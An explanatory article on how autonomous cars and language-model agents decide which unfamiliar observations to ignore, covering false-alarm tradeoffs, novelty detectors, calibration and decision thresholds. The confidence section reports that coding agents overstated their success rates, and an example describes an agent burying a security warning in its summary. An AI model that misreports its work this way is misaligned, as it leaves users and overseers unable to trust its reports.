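# Deciding what an AI agent may safely ignore in open environments

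## What it means for an agent to ignore something

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them over many steps, such as a driverless car or a language model that can run programs, search the web and edit files. Both of these work in open environments, where nobody can list all the possible objects, messages and events in advance, so they keep meeting things their developers did not foresee. An agent ignores something when it carries on as if the thing were not there. Most of these unforeseen things are harmless, but a few are hazards, which will cause harm if the agent ignores them. An agent that reacted to every oddity would get little done, and in traffic it would be dangerous, so any useful agent has to ignore much of what it meets.

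If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag blowing across the road, the driver behind may run into it. The car should drive on, unless the bag has a brick in it or the object is not a bag. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, proposed that a car needs only two classes of object, those that pose a collision hazard and those it may hit, which are generally light enough for the wind to carry. The car would then not have to identify the object, but sorting would still be difficult. Driscoll doubted that automated cars would soon be able to tell a thick streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift in time. *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) tested a simulated car on fifteen obstacles, with free lanes beside it. The car changed lanes for a plastic bag and a shopping bag,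 but not for a garden gnome or a watering can. The paper found no clear line between the objects the car avoided and the rest, except that several of the avoided ones were larger, and size is a poor guide to how much damage an object will do to a car.

A language-model agent faces the same problem in text. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a program, and the agent runs the program's tests. One line in four hundred lines of tool output (whatever a program, web page, file or database returns to the agent) shows that a download skipped its certificate check. On a developer's test machine that line is usually harmless, but very rarely it means that somebody has swapped the real file for a tampered one. User requests can raise the same problem. A user who wants a folder tidied might add that "the old stuff can go", and the agent has to decide whether that means deleting the files or archiving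 them. An agent that asked about every loose phrase would be tiresome to work with, but a wrong guess here could destroy the only copy of someone's work.

### The four outcomes

Two things fix the outcome in all of these cases: whether the thing is a hazard, and whether the agent ignores it.

| | The agent ignores it | The agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a hazard** | Miss: the car drives into a bag full of rubble | Correct reaction: the car brakes or steers round it |
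| **It is harmless** | Correct ignoring: the car drives through an empty bag | False alarm: the car brakes hard for an empty bag |

Both misses and false alarms hurt people. *Lost and Found* (2016), a paper on detecting small obstacles, cites older American figures of 25,000 crashes a year from road debris, as reported in 2004, and about 150 deaths in 2011 from accidents involving lost cargo. Those accidents involved human drivers, which gives some idea of how hard the task is. *HazardNet* (2023), which presents a debris detector, warns that braking harshly for debris that is not there can cause severe highway accidents. Peter Ladkin, to whom Driscoll was replying, likewise expected needless emergency braking to produce "lots of tail-enders". The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has since documented the problem in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). Zoox, a robotaxi company,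 said its software sometimes "braked unnecessarily hard", and NHTSA concluded that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries.

Sudden braking and swerving can also injure people inside the car. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, counted at least 24 such injuries in Zoox and Waymo cars in 2024 and 2025. Not all of these were false alarms. One test driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children who were in its path. At low speed, a false alarm mostly wastes time. The shuttle in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) treated steam from a heating system as an obstacle and would wait until such obstacles went away.

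An agent seldom knows whether something is a hazard. At best it has an estimated probability, and its threshold is the estimate above which it stops ignoring the thing. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe varied the threshold in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), in which student pilots flew a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of conflicting air traffic. With a neutral threshold, the alert caught 36 of 46 real conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 and sounded for 16, which meant six fewer misses and six more false alarms. Reducing both would have required a better detector.

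How well a threshold works also depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated agent gives each of many things a 5% chance of being a hazard, about 5% of them are hazards. If 20% of the things a poorly calibrated agent rates at 5% are hazards, a 10% threshold would still lead it to ignore all of them, even though the rule appears cautious.

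### How the two kinds of agent work

A driving system senses its surroundings, classifies the objects it detects, predicts how each will move, and plans a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into objects, and a later component predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates a trajectory. A separate validation layer then checks that trajectory.

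A language-model agent reads, reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model gathers the instructions and the conversation into a prompt, and the model either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. When the prompt grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

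### Three ways of ignoring

An agent may never detect something, detect it but dismiss it, or react to it too weakly. These failures occur at different stages, and fixing one often does not fix another.

An agent may fail to register something because of an error in sensing, classifying or reading. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) reports tests of driving software against ordinary roadside objects. The perception stage mistook several trash bins for vehicles and ignored shopping carts, warning stands and trash bags altogether. Ignoring a trash bag may well be right, but if perception drops the bag, the planner cannot account for it, and a correct result is luck. An agent can also lose track of something it has already registered. The shuttle that waited for steam braked correctly for a fallen traffic cone, then moved off again and crushed it, apparently because the cone was now in a blind spot.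 A language-model agent can similarly lose information when the software shortens its prompt. If the line about the certificate check is cut, the agent cannot take it into account in later reasoning.

Dismissal happens later, when the agent has noticed something and judges that it does not matter. After a Waymo car hit a telephone pole in Phoenix, *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024) described a software error that had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. The car was pulling over at low speed in an alleyway, with no passengers aboard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Sharper sensors would probably not have helped, since the fault lay in the estimate of what a collision would do. An agent can also be wrong to dismiss something that does not block its path. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead with the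 lanes beside it clear, where a planner that checked only for free space would drive past. The company uses a model that interprets camera images to judge that the fire matters, so that the car can turn round or take another route. A language-model agent dismisses the line about the certificate when it reads the line, reasons that test machines often produce such lines, and continues, which will be the right decision most of the time.

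An agent that reacts too weakly to something partly ignores it, behaving as if it were smaller or less urgent than it is. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road "may slow but not stop". A coding agent does much the same if it installs the suspect download and then mentions the skipped check in the last line of its summary. The user learns of the problem after the harm is possible, so the outcome is closer to a miss than to a correct reaction.

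Failing to register something and dismissing it can look identical from outside. Waymo cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones, and the defect description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a failure to register it, while prioritising other hazards is closer to dismissal. An engineer would look for the two causes in different parts of the system.

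### Why rare hazards push designers towards ignoring more

The share of all odd things met that are hazards is the base rate, and in most open environments it is very low. Its effect on alarms is larger than most people expect. Suppose an agent meets 1,000,000 odd objects, of which 100 are hazards, so that the base rate is 1 in 10,000. Its detector catches 99% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of harmless things. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and misses one hazard. The other 999,900 objects are harmless, and 1% of them makes 9,999 false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that any one alarm is real:

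P(hazard | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same figures for a medical test, then applied the reasoning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba had already reached the same conclusion about devices that warn drivers of collisions, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Collisions are so rare that even if a system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false.

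Catching more hazards barely changes this. A detector that caught all 100 would add only one true alarm to the 99. The rate at which it flags harmless things matters far more, and would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be real. In Axelsson's network example, with 20 suspicious records in a million, a detector that catches all 20 still needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Progress towards such rates has been slow. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates near 1 in 100, though a rare exception reached 1 in 1,000.

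For a car that brakes at each alarm, the worked example means 9,999 needless stops for 99 useful ones. A higher threshold would reduce the needless stops but miss more hazards. If a stricter setting catches 80% of the hazards and flags only 0.1% of the harmless things, false alarms drop from 9,999 to about 1,000, and misses rise from 1 to 20. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) includes the same tradeoff in a model of mass screening, where stricter criteria miss a larger fraction of the true targets. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, but designers are under more pressure to reduce false alarms, because passengers notice needless stops every day, whereas the extra misses are spread over a million encounters and may not appear in testing at all. Judging an agent by raw accuracy also favors ignoring too much. The original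 detector is right about 99% of the objects, and an agent that ignored everything would be right about 99.99% of them while missing every hazard.

A person who handles alarms may come to ignore them. Axelsson thought that a low share of real alarms would soon teach a security officer to disregard all of them, and cited research on power stations and other plants in which operators stopped trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. Not all the evidence favours higher thresholds, however. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alarms were justified, because pilots complied less readily with the alert that gave more of them, yet judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. But a false alert in their cockpit required only a glance at a display, which is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, and more than half of the aircraft posed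 real conflicts. With the same catch and false-alarm rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one alert in 5,000 would have been genuine.

A designer can also have the agent check again before it acts. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the original 10,098 alarms to about 98 true ones and 100 false ones. Independence is hard to achieve, because steam that looks like a solid object to a lidar sensor will probably still look like one a second later. A car at motorway speed may also not have time for a second check.

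## Detecting that something is unfamiliar

An agent has to detect that something is unusual before it can decide whether to ignore it. Most detectors compute a novelty score, which measures how much an observation differs from the agent's training data or predictions. The agent flags any observation whose score passes a cut-off. There are several ways to compute the score, and each misses some kinds of novelty.

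### Scores from a classifier

Many novelty scores start from a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a car's classifier knows only cars, trucks and cyclists. For each object it produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. An object rated 98% car scores 0.02, and one rated 40% car, 35% truck and 25% cyclist scores 0.60. The score flags an unfamiliar object only if the network gives no class a high probability. Softmax divides the full 100% among the known classes, here car, truck and cyclist, so a sofa lying in the road may still be rated 98% truck.

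Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label fits an image differs from unfamiliarity with the image. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two. The opposite error occurs with ordinary photographs of several objects, which leave a classifier unsure even though it trained on many like them. When the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 image classifiers.

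The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax throws away. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ_c exp(f_c / T)

where T is a constant, usually 1. Familiar inputs tend to have strongly negative energy and unfamiliar ones less negative energy, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. Take a classifier with two classes. Logits of 12 and 4 give the first class 99.97%, and so do logits of 2 and −6, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The energies are about −12 and −2, which shows that the second input matched the network's classes much less strongly. The energy score still fails when an unfamiliar object strongly triggers a known class, and it was among the scores that let through most of the unfamiliar images in the tests by Li and colleagues.

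Another approach looks one layer earlier, at the features, the list of numbers z from which the network computes its logits. The developer runs the training data through the network, averages the features of each class to get a centre μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together around those centres. The novelty score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, here in squared form:

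d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Dividing by the usual variation gives little weight to a large deviation in a direction where familiar inputs also vary a lot. The weakness of this method is that a classifier learns only the features it needs for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of the cats. A random dog scored as more novel than a random familiar image with probability 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In larger networks, detection by distance improved by more than ten percentage points on average when the team kept only the features that mattered. But which features mattered depended on the unfamiliar images, which an agent in an open environment does not have in advance. Another method measures distance to the nearest training examples. *CORE* (2026) describes how,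 in spaces with many dimensions, a few examples become the nearest neighbours of a great many others, so unfamiliar inputs can seem close to familiar ones.

### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. If one rates an object 99% car and another rates it 99% truck, their average is an even split. Two networks that each say 50% have the same average, but they agree with each other. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it separates the two cases:

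disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

This gives 0.64 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Disagreement fails to detect any unfamiliar object that all the networks classify as the same familiar thing. Li and colleagues point out that more training data can make this worse, because the networks converge on the same answers for all inputs, including those absent from their training data.

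Li and colleagues tested a seemingly more direct solution, adding an "anything else" class to a single network, but it worked only for things that resembled the class's training examples. They trained the network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

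### Surprise in a world model

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe next. The agent can compare each observation with the model's prediction, so it may notice when a familiar object behaves oddly or appears where nothing was expected. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to decide which observations an agent should discard.

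Their main agent uses DreamerV3, a world model that keeps a running summary h of what has happened so far. From h alone it predicts a probability distribution p over the current state of the world, z. After it receives the observation x, it forms a revised distribution q. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the revision moved:

surprise = KL[ q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

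Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the lane ahead is clear. A camera image that raises this to 92% produces a surprise of about 0.002, and one that lowers it to 5% produces about 2.0. Either a stopped lorry or mud on the lens could cause the larger surprise.

With several sensors, the agent computes the surprise from each one separately, switches them off one by one starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. The team hid random inputs during training because a missing sensor would otherwise raise the surprise. They then tested the agent in two simulators, CARLA for urban driving and Safety Gymnasium for navigation around hazards. They disrupted the sensors with glare, random noise, blocked views, flicker or delayed images, but always left at least one working. In CARLA, with up to five sensors failing, an ordinary agent's score often fell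 to near zero or below, while the agent that switched off surprising sensors lost much less.

An agent with a single camera has no other camera to switch to. Instead, it measures the average difference between the image and the world model's reconstruction of it, which is made without using earlier frames. If this error is more than five standard deviations from its average in normal driving, the agent discards the image and acts on its predicted next state. When it later accepts an image, it realigns its internal state to match. On CARLA's four-lane road, this method scored highest under every type of corruption. Corrupting more frames generally hurt performance more than corrupting each frame more heavily.

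The team also compared other ways to reject images on that road, with three-quarters of the frames corrupted. A classifier trained to spot random noise scored an average of 572 when the corruption was random noise, but −578 under glare. Rejection based on surprise scored only 242 under noise and 100 under glare, with large variation between runs, but its score stayed positive under all five types of corruption. This breadth is the main attraction of a general novelty score, which doesn't require anyone to list the faults in advance.

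Another test used Cosmos, a world model that generates video, on a clip of a robot arm pouring liquid. With 75% of the input corrupted, rejection raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. This shows that the method works with a very different world model, but the test measured how good the video looked, and no agent had to act on it.

In all of these experiments, the sensors were wrong and the world model's expectations were roughly right. If the world really changes, the same rule can make the agent ignore the change. If a child runs into the road and only the front camera shows it, that camera becomes the most surprising sensor, so the agent may switch it off and rely on sensors that still show an empty road. A real change would often produce surprising but consistent readings from several sensors at once, whereas glare mostly affects cameras, but the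 selection rule doesn't use that difference.

The single-camera agent has a slightly different weakness. If an overturned lorry fills the view, the world model may be unable to reconstruct it, and the agent would then discard the image and drive on along the clear road it predicted. A small strange object would barely change an error averaged over the whole image, so the agent would accept the frame. But the method also cleans up mildly noisy frames by replacing them with the model's reconstruction, which might leave the object out. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent relying on predictions could take a precaution such as pulling over. That would help if the camera were broken, but the car could still hit the lorry while pulling over.

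An appendix describes a few tests in the survival game Crafter in which the world itself changed. In one, some cows attacked the player as zombies do. In another, an enemy appeared harmless on the agent's danger map. Relying on a single input tended to return the agent to predictable behaviour in these cases, but that does not mean the agent recognised the new enemy. The paper treats these tests as outside its main scope.

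### Unknown objects on the road

Road-anomaly benchmarks test novelty scores on real photographs. A detector scores every pixel, and researchers usually report its false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary pixels it flags when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced the best-known benchmark, with one track for unusual objects anywhere in a street scene and another for obstacles on the road ahead. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, which includes low-light scenes and allows tests on streets unlike those in the training data.

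The table compares two recent detectors, SAFe and LARAD, with two earlier ones, UNO and PixOOD. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely the features at each point would be in ordinary street scenes, then averages the scores over whole objects. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) trains a network to detect objects in the wrong place. For the ISSU columns, the detectors were trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, and tested on still images from ISSU.

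| False alarms at 95% detection | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | ISSU, obstacles | ISSU, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.2% | 2.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| PixOOD | 0.3% | 54.3% | 5.1% | 73.7% |
| LARAD | 0.07% | 2.5% | no result | no result |
| SAFe | 0.04% | 4.1% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

The problem looks nearly solved on the older benchmark but not on ISSU. After training on ISSU's own streets, UNO flagged only 3.0% of ordinary pixels in the ISSU anomaly images, so most of its collapse came from the change of scenery. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) similarly reports that detectors trained on German roads produced many false alarms on Indian roads, and more at night. The older benchmark is also small, with 100 test images in its anomaly track and 412 in its obstacle track, according to *OoDIS* (2024).

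These percentages do not directly show how often an agent would stop needlessly. On an image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, 0.04% is about 840 pixels and 16.9% is about 354,000, but 840 pixels could be scattered specks or one convincing false object. The missing 5% could be the edges of many objects or the whole of a small one. The methods also differ in speed. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres. LARAD takes 0.07 seconds, during which the car travels about one metre, though it was timed on different hardware.

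SAFe also shows how a detector can filter something out before it reaches a planner. It gives every region that looks like road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky the lowest novelty score in the image. This removes false alarms such as drawings on the road surface, but it could also hide a hazard that the software classifies as part of the road, perhaps a hole or a sheet of ice.

### Novelty is not danger

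Even a perfect novelty detector would not be enough to decide what an agent can safely ignore. Suppose a car meets 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and that 20 of the unfamiliar objects and 30 of the familiar ones are hazards. A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 unfamiliar objects, 980 of them harmless, and would miss 30 of the 50 hazards. Improving on this requires measuring something other than novelty.

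Many hazards are familiar. A Waymo car in Phoenix hit an ordinary telephone pole, and many programs routinely output a line reporting a skipped certificate check. Mu and colleagues note that a traffic cone is harmless beside the road but hazardous in the lane, and that detectors that look for unusual textures tend to overlook it in both places. They therefore cut ordinary objects out of street scenes and pasted them onto the road to make more than 6,000 training images, which improved detection. Their detector still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains because neither had appeared in its training scenes.

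Benchmark scoring can contain the same confusion. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that 26 types of obstacle in the *Lost and Found* images appear in both the training and test sets, and says they should count as background for anomaly detection. Scoring would then penalize a detector for flagging one of them, even in the middle of the lane.

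### From a score to a probability of harm

To decide whether to ignore something, an agent needs the probability that it is a hazard. By Bayes' theorem, an object with novelty score s has

P(hazard | s) = p(s | hazard) · P(hazard) / p(s)

A novelty detector can at best indicate how often ordinary things produce a score like s, not how often hazards produce one or how common hazards are. Developers have to learn both from past cases where someone recorded whether the object was a hazard. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the standard methods for turning raw scores into usable probabilities. Histogram binning groups cases with similar scores and uses the share of hazards in each group. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), choosing a and b to match the records. Novelty alone would give a cone in the lane and the same cone on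 the verge the same probability, so the estimate also needs the object's position, size and movement. The estimate will also be wrong if hazards become more or less common, for instance when a car moves from city streets to a road full of lorries with loose loads.

To measure calibration, an evaluator groups the agent's estimates and compares each group with what happened. The table shows a hypothetical agent's ratings of 1,000 odd objects.

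| Estimated chance of a hazard | Objects | Average estimate | Actual hazards | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 800 | 3% | 40 | 5% | 2 points |
| 10–30% | 120 | 20% | 18 | 15% | 5 points |
| 30–60% | 50 | 45% | 15 | 30% | 15 points |
| 60–100% | 30 | 80% | 15 | 50% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each row weighted by its number of objects:

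0.80 × 2 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.03 × 30 = 3.85 points

An average error below four points is not very reassuring here, because the 800 low-rated objects dominate it. Those objects include 40 of the 88 hazards, although the agent's estimates imply only 24 among them. With a threshold of 10%, the agent would ignore all 40.

A low calibration error does not show that an agent can tell hazards from harmless things. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant estimate equal to the overall rate has no calibration error. An agent that rated every object here at 8.8% would therefore have a perfect score, but with the same threshold it would ignore all 88 hazards. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)² where y is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, gives some credit for telling cases apart. If each object receives its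 row's average estimate, the agent in the table scores 0.076 and the constant one 0.080, where lower is better. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score does not depend on how the objects are grouped.

### What language models say about their own confidence

Developers can ask a language model to state a probability along with its answer. Most research on this tests how well that probability predicts whether the answer is right, which is related to spotting hazards but easier to check. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. The stated chance rose as the allowed error grew, but by less than the true chance did. When the guess had to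 be within one year, the models stated 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

The models also tended to give round numbers. In the same test, those without extended reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. This is a serious limitation when the base rate is 1 in 10,000, because a model that answers in steps of 5% cannot distinguish a rare hazard from an impossible one.

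Later models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was among the newest.

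Models' confidence about long tasks has been much less reliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review code changes that agents built on the same models had written for 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of its changes worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, and 22% worked. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. In one case, a standard reviewer gave a faulty change an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that the program would still leave out a new field and gave it 25%. A more recent evaluation, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), found that agents still overestimated their results on average, but by less when they had more information.

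Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex, cutting the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so a working change still had only a 58% chance of being rated higher than a broken one. An agent could use estimates like these to predict how often it would be wrong, but not to reliably identify which changes were broken.

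A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated signals of accuracy in models' internal activity, almost unrelated to the signals that set their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal accuracy signals substantially reduced the calibration error. Developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot apply this method because they lack access to the model's internal activity.

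## Weighing a missed hazard against a false alarm

An agent that knows the probability of a hazard still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. The usual method, from statistical decision theory (the study of choices between actions with uncertain results), is to calculate the average loss from each action and choose the action with the smallest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this method for programs that learn from data. The losses can include wasted time and injuries as well as money, provided they are all measured on one scale.

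### The threshold for two actions

Suppose the agent can only ignore a thing or react to it. Let p be the probability that the thing is a hazard, C_miss the cost of ignoring a hazard, and C_false the cost of reacting to something harmless. For now, correct choices cost nothing. Ignoring then costs p × C_miss on average and reacting costs (1 − p) × C_false, so the agent should ignore the thing when

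p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

A car sees a bag ahead on an empty road. If hitting a bag of rubble does 1,000 units of harm and a needless stop does 1, the car should brake when the chance of rubble is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In dense traffic, hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. If that raises the harm of a needless stop to 50, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. If the car estimates a 1% chance that the bag holds rubble, the expected harm of ignoring it is 10 in either place, while the expected harm of braking is about 1 on the empty road and about 50 in traffic. The car should therefore brake on the empty road and drive over the bag in traffic.

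The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so anyone who knows the threshold can work out that ratio. A threshold of 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that chooses a threshold is therefore implicitly choosing a ratio, even if it has never discussed how bad a collision is.

The harm from each kind of error often varies from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% when it approves a genuine one. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. So the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above about 2.3%. The bank should therefore sometimes refuse a large payment that is probably genuine, just as a car should sometimes brake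 for an object that is probably harmless.

Even a correct reaction usually involves some loss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example with a loss of 5 for an unneeded intervention, 95 for an undetected disease, and 15 for a disease that doctors detect and treat. Intervening when the patient has the disease therefore reduces the loss by 80 rather than 95, which raises the threshold from 5% to 5/85, or 5.9%. The threshold rises further when a reaction comes too late to help much. If braking in traffic would only halve the damage from the bag of rubble, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

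### Looking again or asking

Agents can often do something between ignoring a possible hazard and reacting to it. A car can slow down and look again, and a language-model agent can run another check or ask its user. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should decline when the average loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from declining.

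Suppose this third action costs a fixed amount d and always settles the doubt. It is cheaper than ignoring when d < p × C_miss and cheaper than reacting when d < (1 − p) × C_false, so it is the best choice when

d / C_miss < p < 1 − d / C_false

If d is 2 and the other costs are those for dense traffic, the range runs from 0.2% to 96%.

| Chance of a hazard | Average cost of ignoring | Average cost of braking | Cost of looking again | Cheapest action |
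|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 2 | Ignore |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 2 | Look again |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 2 | Look again |
| 98% | 980 | 1 | 2 | Brake |

With only two choices, the car would have ignored the bag that had a 1% chance of being a hazard, but now it should look again. On the empty road, a second look is never worthwhile because it carries a penalty of 2, while a needless stop carries a penalty of only 1.

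Real checks are sometimes wrong, which considerably narrows the range where a second look is the best choice. If the look catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 10% of harmless things, it is best only when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.8% and 30%. Above 30%, the car should brake at once, since the look would miss one hazard in ten. Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, testing and treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives the two thresholds for that choice from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

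Suppose the coding agent reads a line about a skipped certificate check, the chance of a tampered file is 1 in 10,000, and cleaning up after one would take 100,000 minutes. Ignoring the line would then lead to 10 minutes of cleanup on average. The agent could compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one its publisher lists. If that takes a minute, it is worth doing. Interrupting the user for 15 minutes would take more time than ignoring the line would on average, and it would help only if the person who receives the question can answer it.

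Developers may struggle to put d on the same scale as the other costs. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. A developer can limit the average cost of errors in the cases the agent decides for itself, and have it decide as many as the limit allows. Or the developer can fix the share of cases the agent must decide and minimise the cost of errors among them. They proved that both lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected cost of the best answer. But finding that threshold requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs, which developers know only roughly in an open environment.

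### How long to keep looking

If the agent is still unsure after one observation, it can make more. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from 1945, the agent updates the probability of a hazard after each observation. It reacts if the probability is above an upper limit, ignores the thing if it is below a lower limit, and otherwise looks again. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) recounts how Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. With suitable limits, the test also minimises the combined loss from errors and observations, although calculating the limits from those losses can be hard.

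Suppose a hazard appears solid in 80% of looks and a harmless object in 20%. Each look in which the object appears solid multiplies the odds of a hazard by 4, and each look in which it appears soft divides them by 4. The car starts with a 1% estimate that the object is a hazard, and it ignores the object below 0.1% and brakes above 90%. If the object appears soft in the first two looks, the estimate falls to 0.06% and the car ignores it. If it appears solid every time, the estimate rises to 3.9%, 14%, 39%, 72% and then 91%, and the car brakes after the fifth look.

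This calculation treats each look as independent evidence. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two limits is generally not the best one when the observations depend on each other. If the later looks only repeat the first, as they may with steam, the five looks provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a hazard is 3.9% instead of 91%. A car relying on the 91% figure would brake hard in traffic for something it should have ignored.

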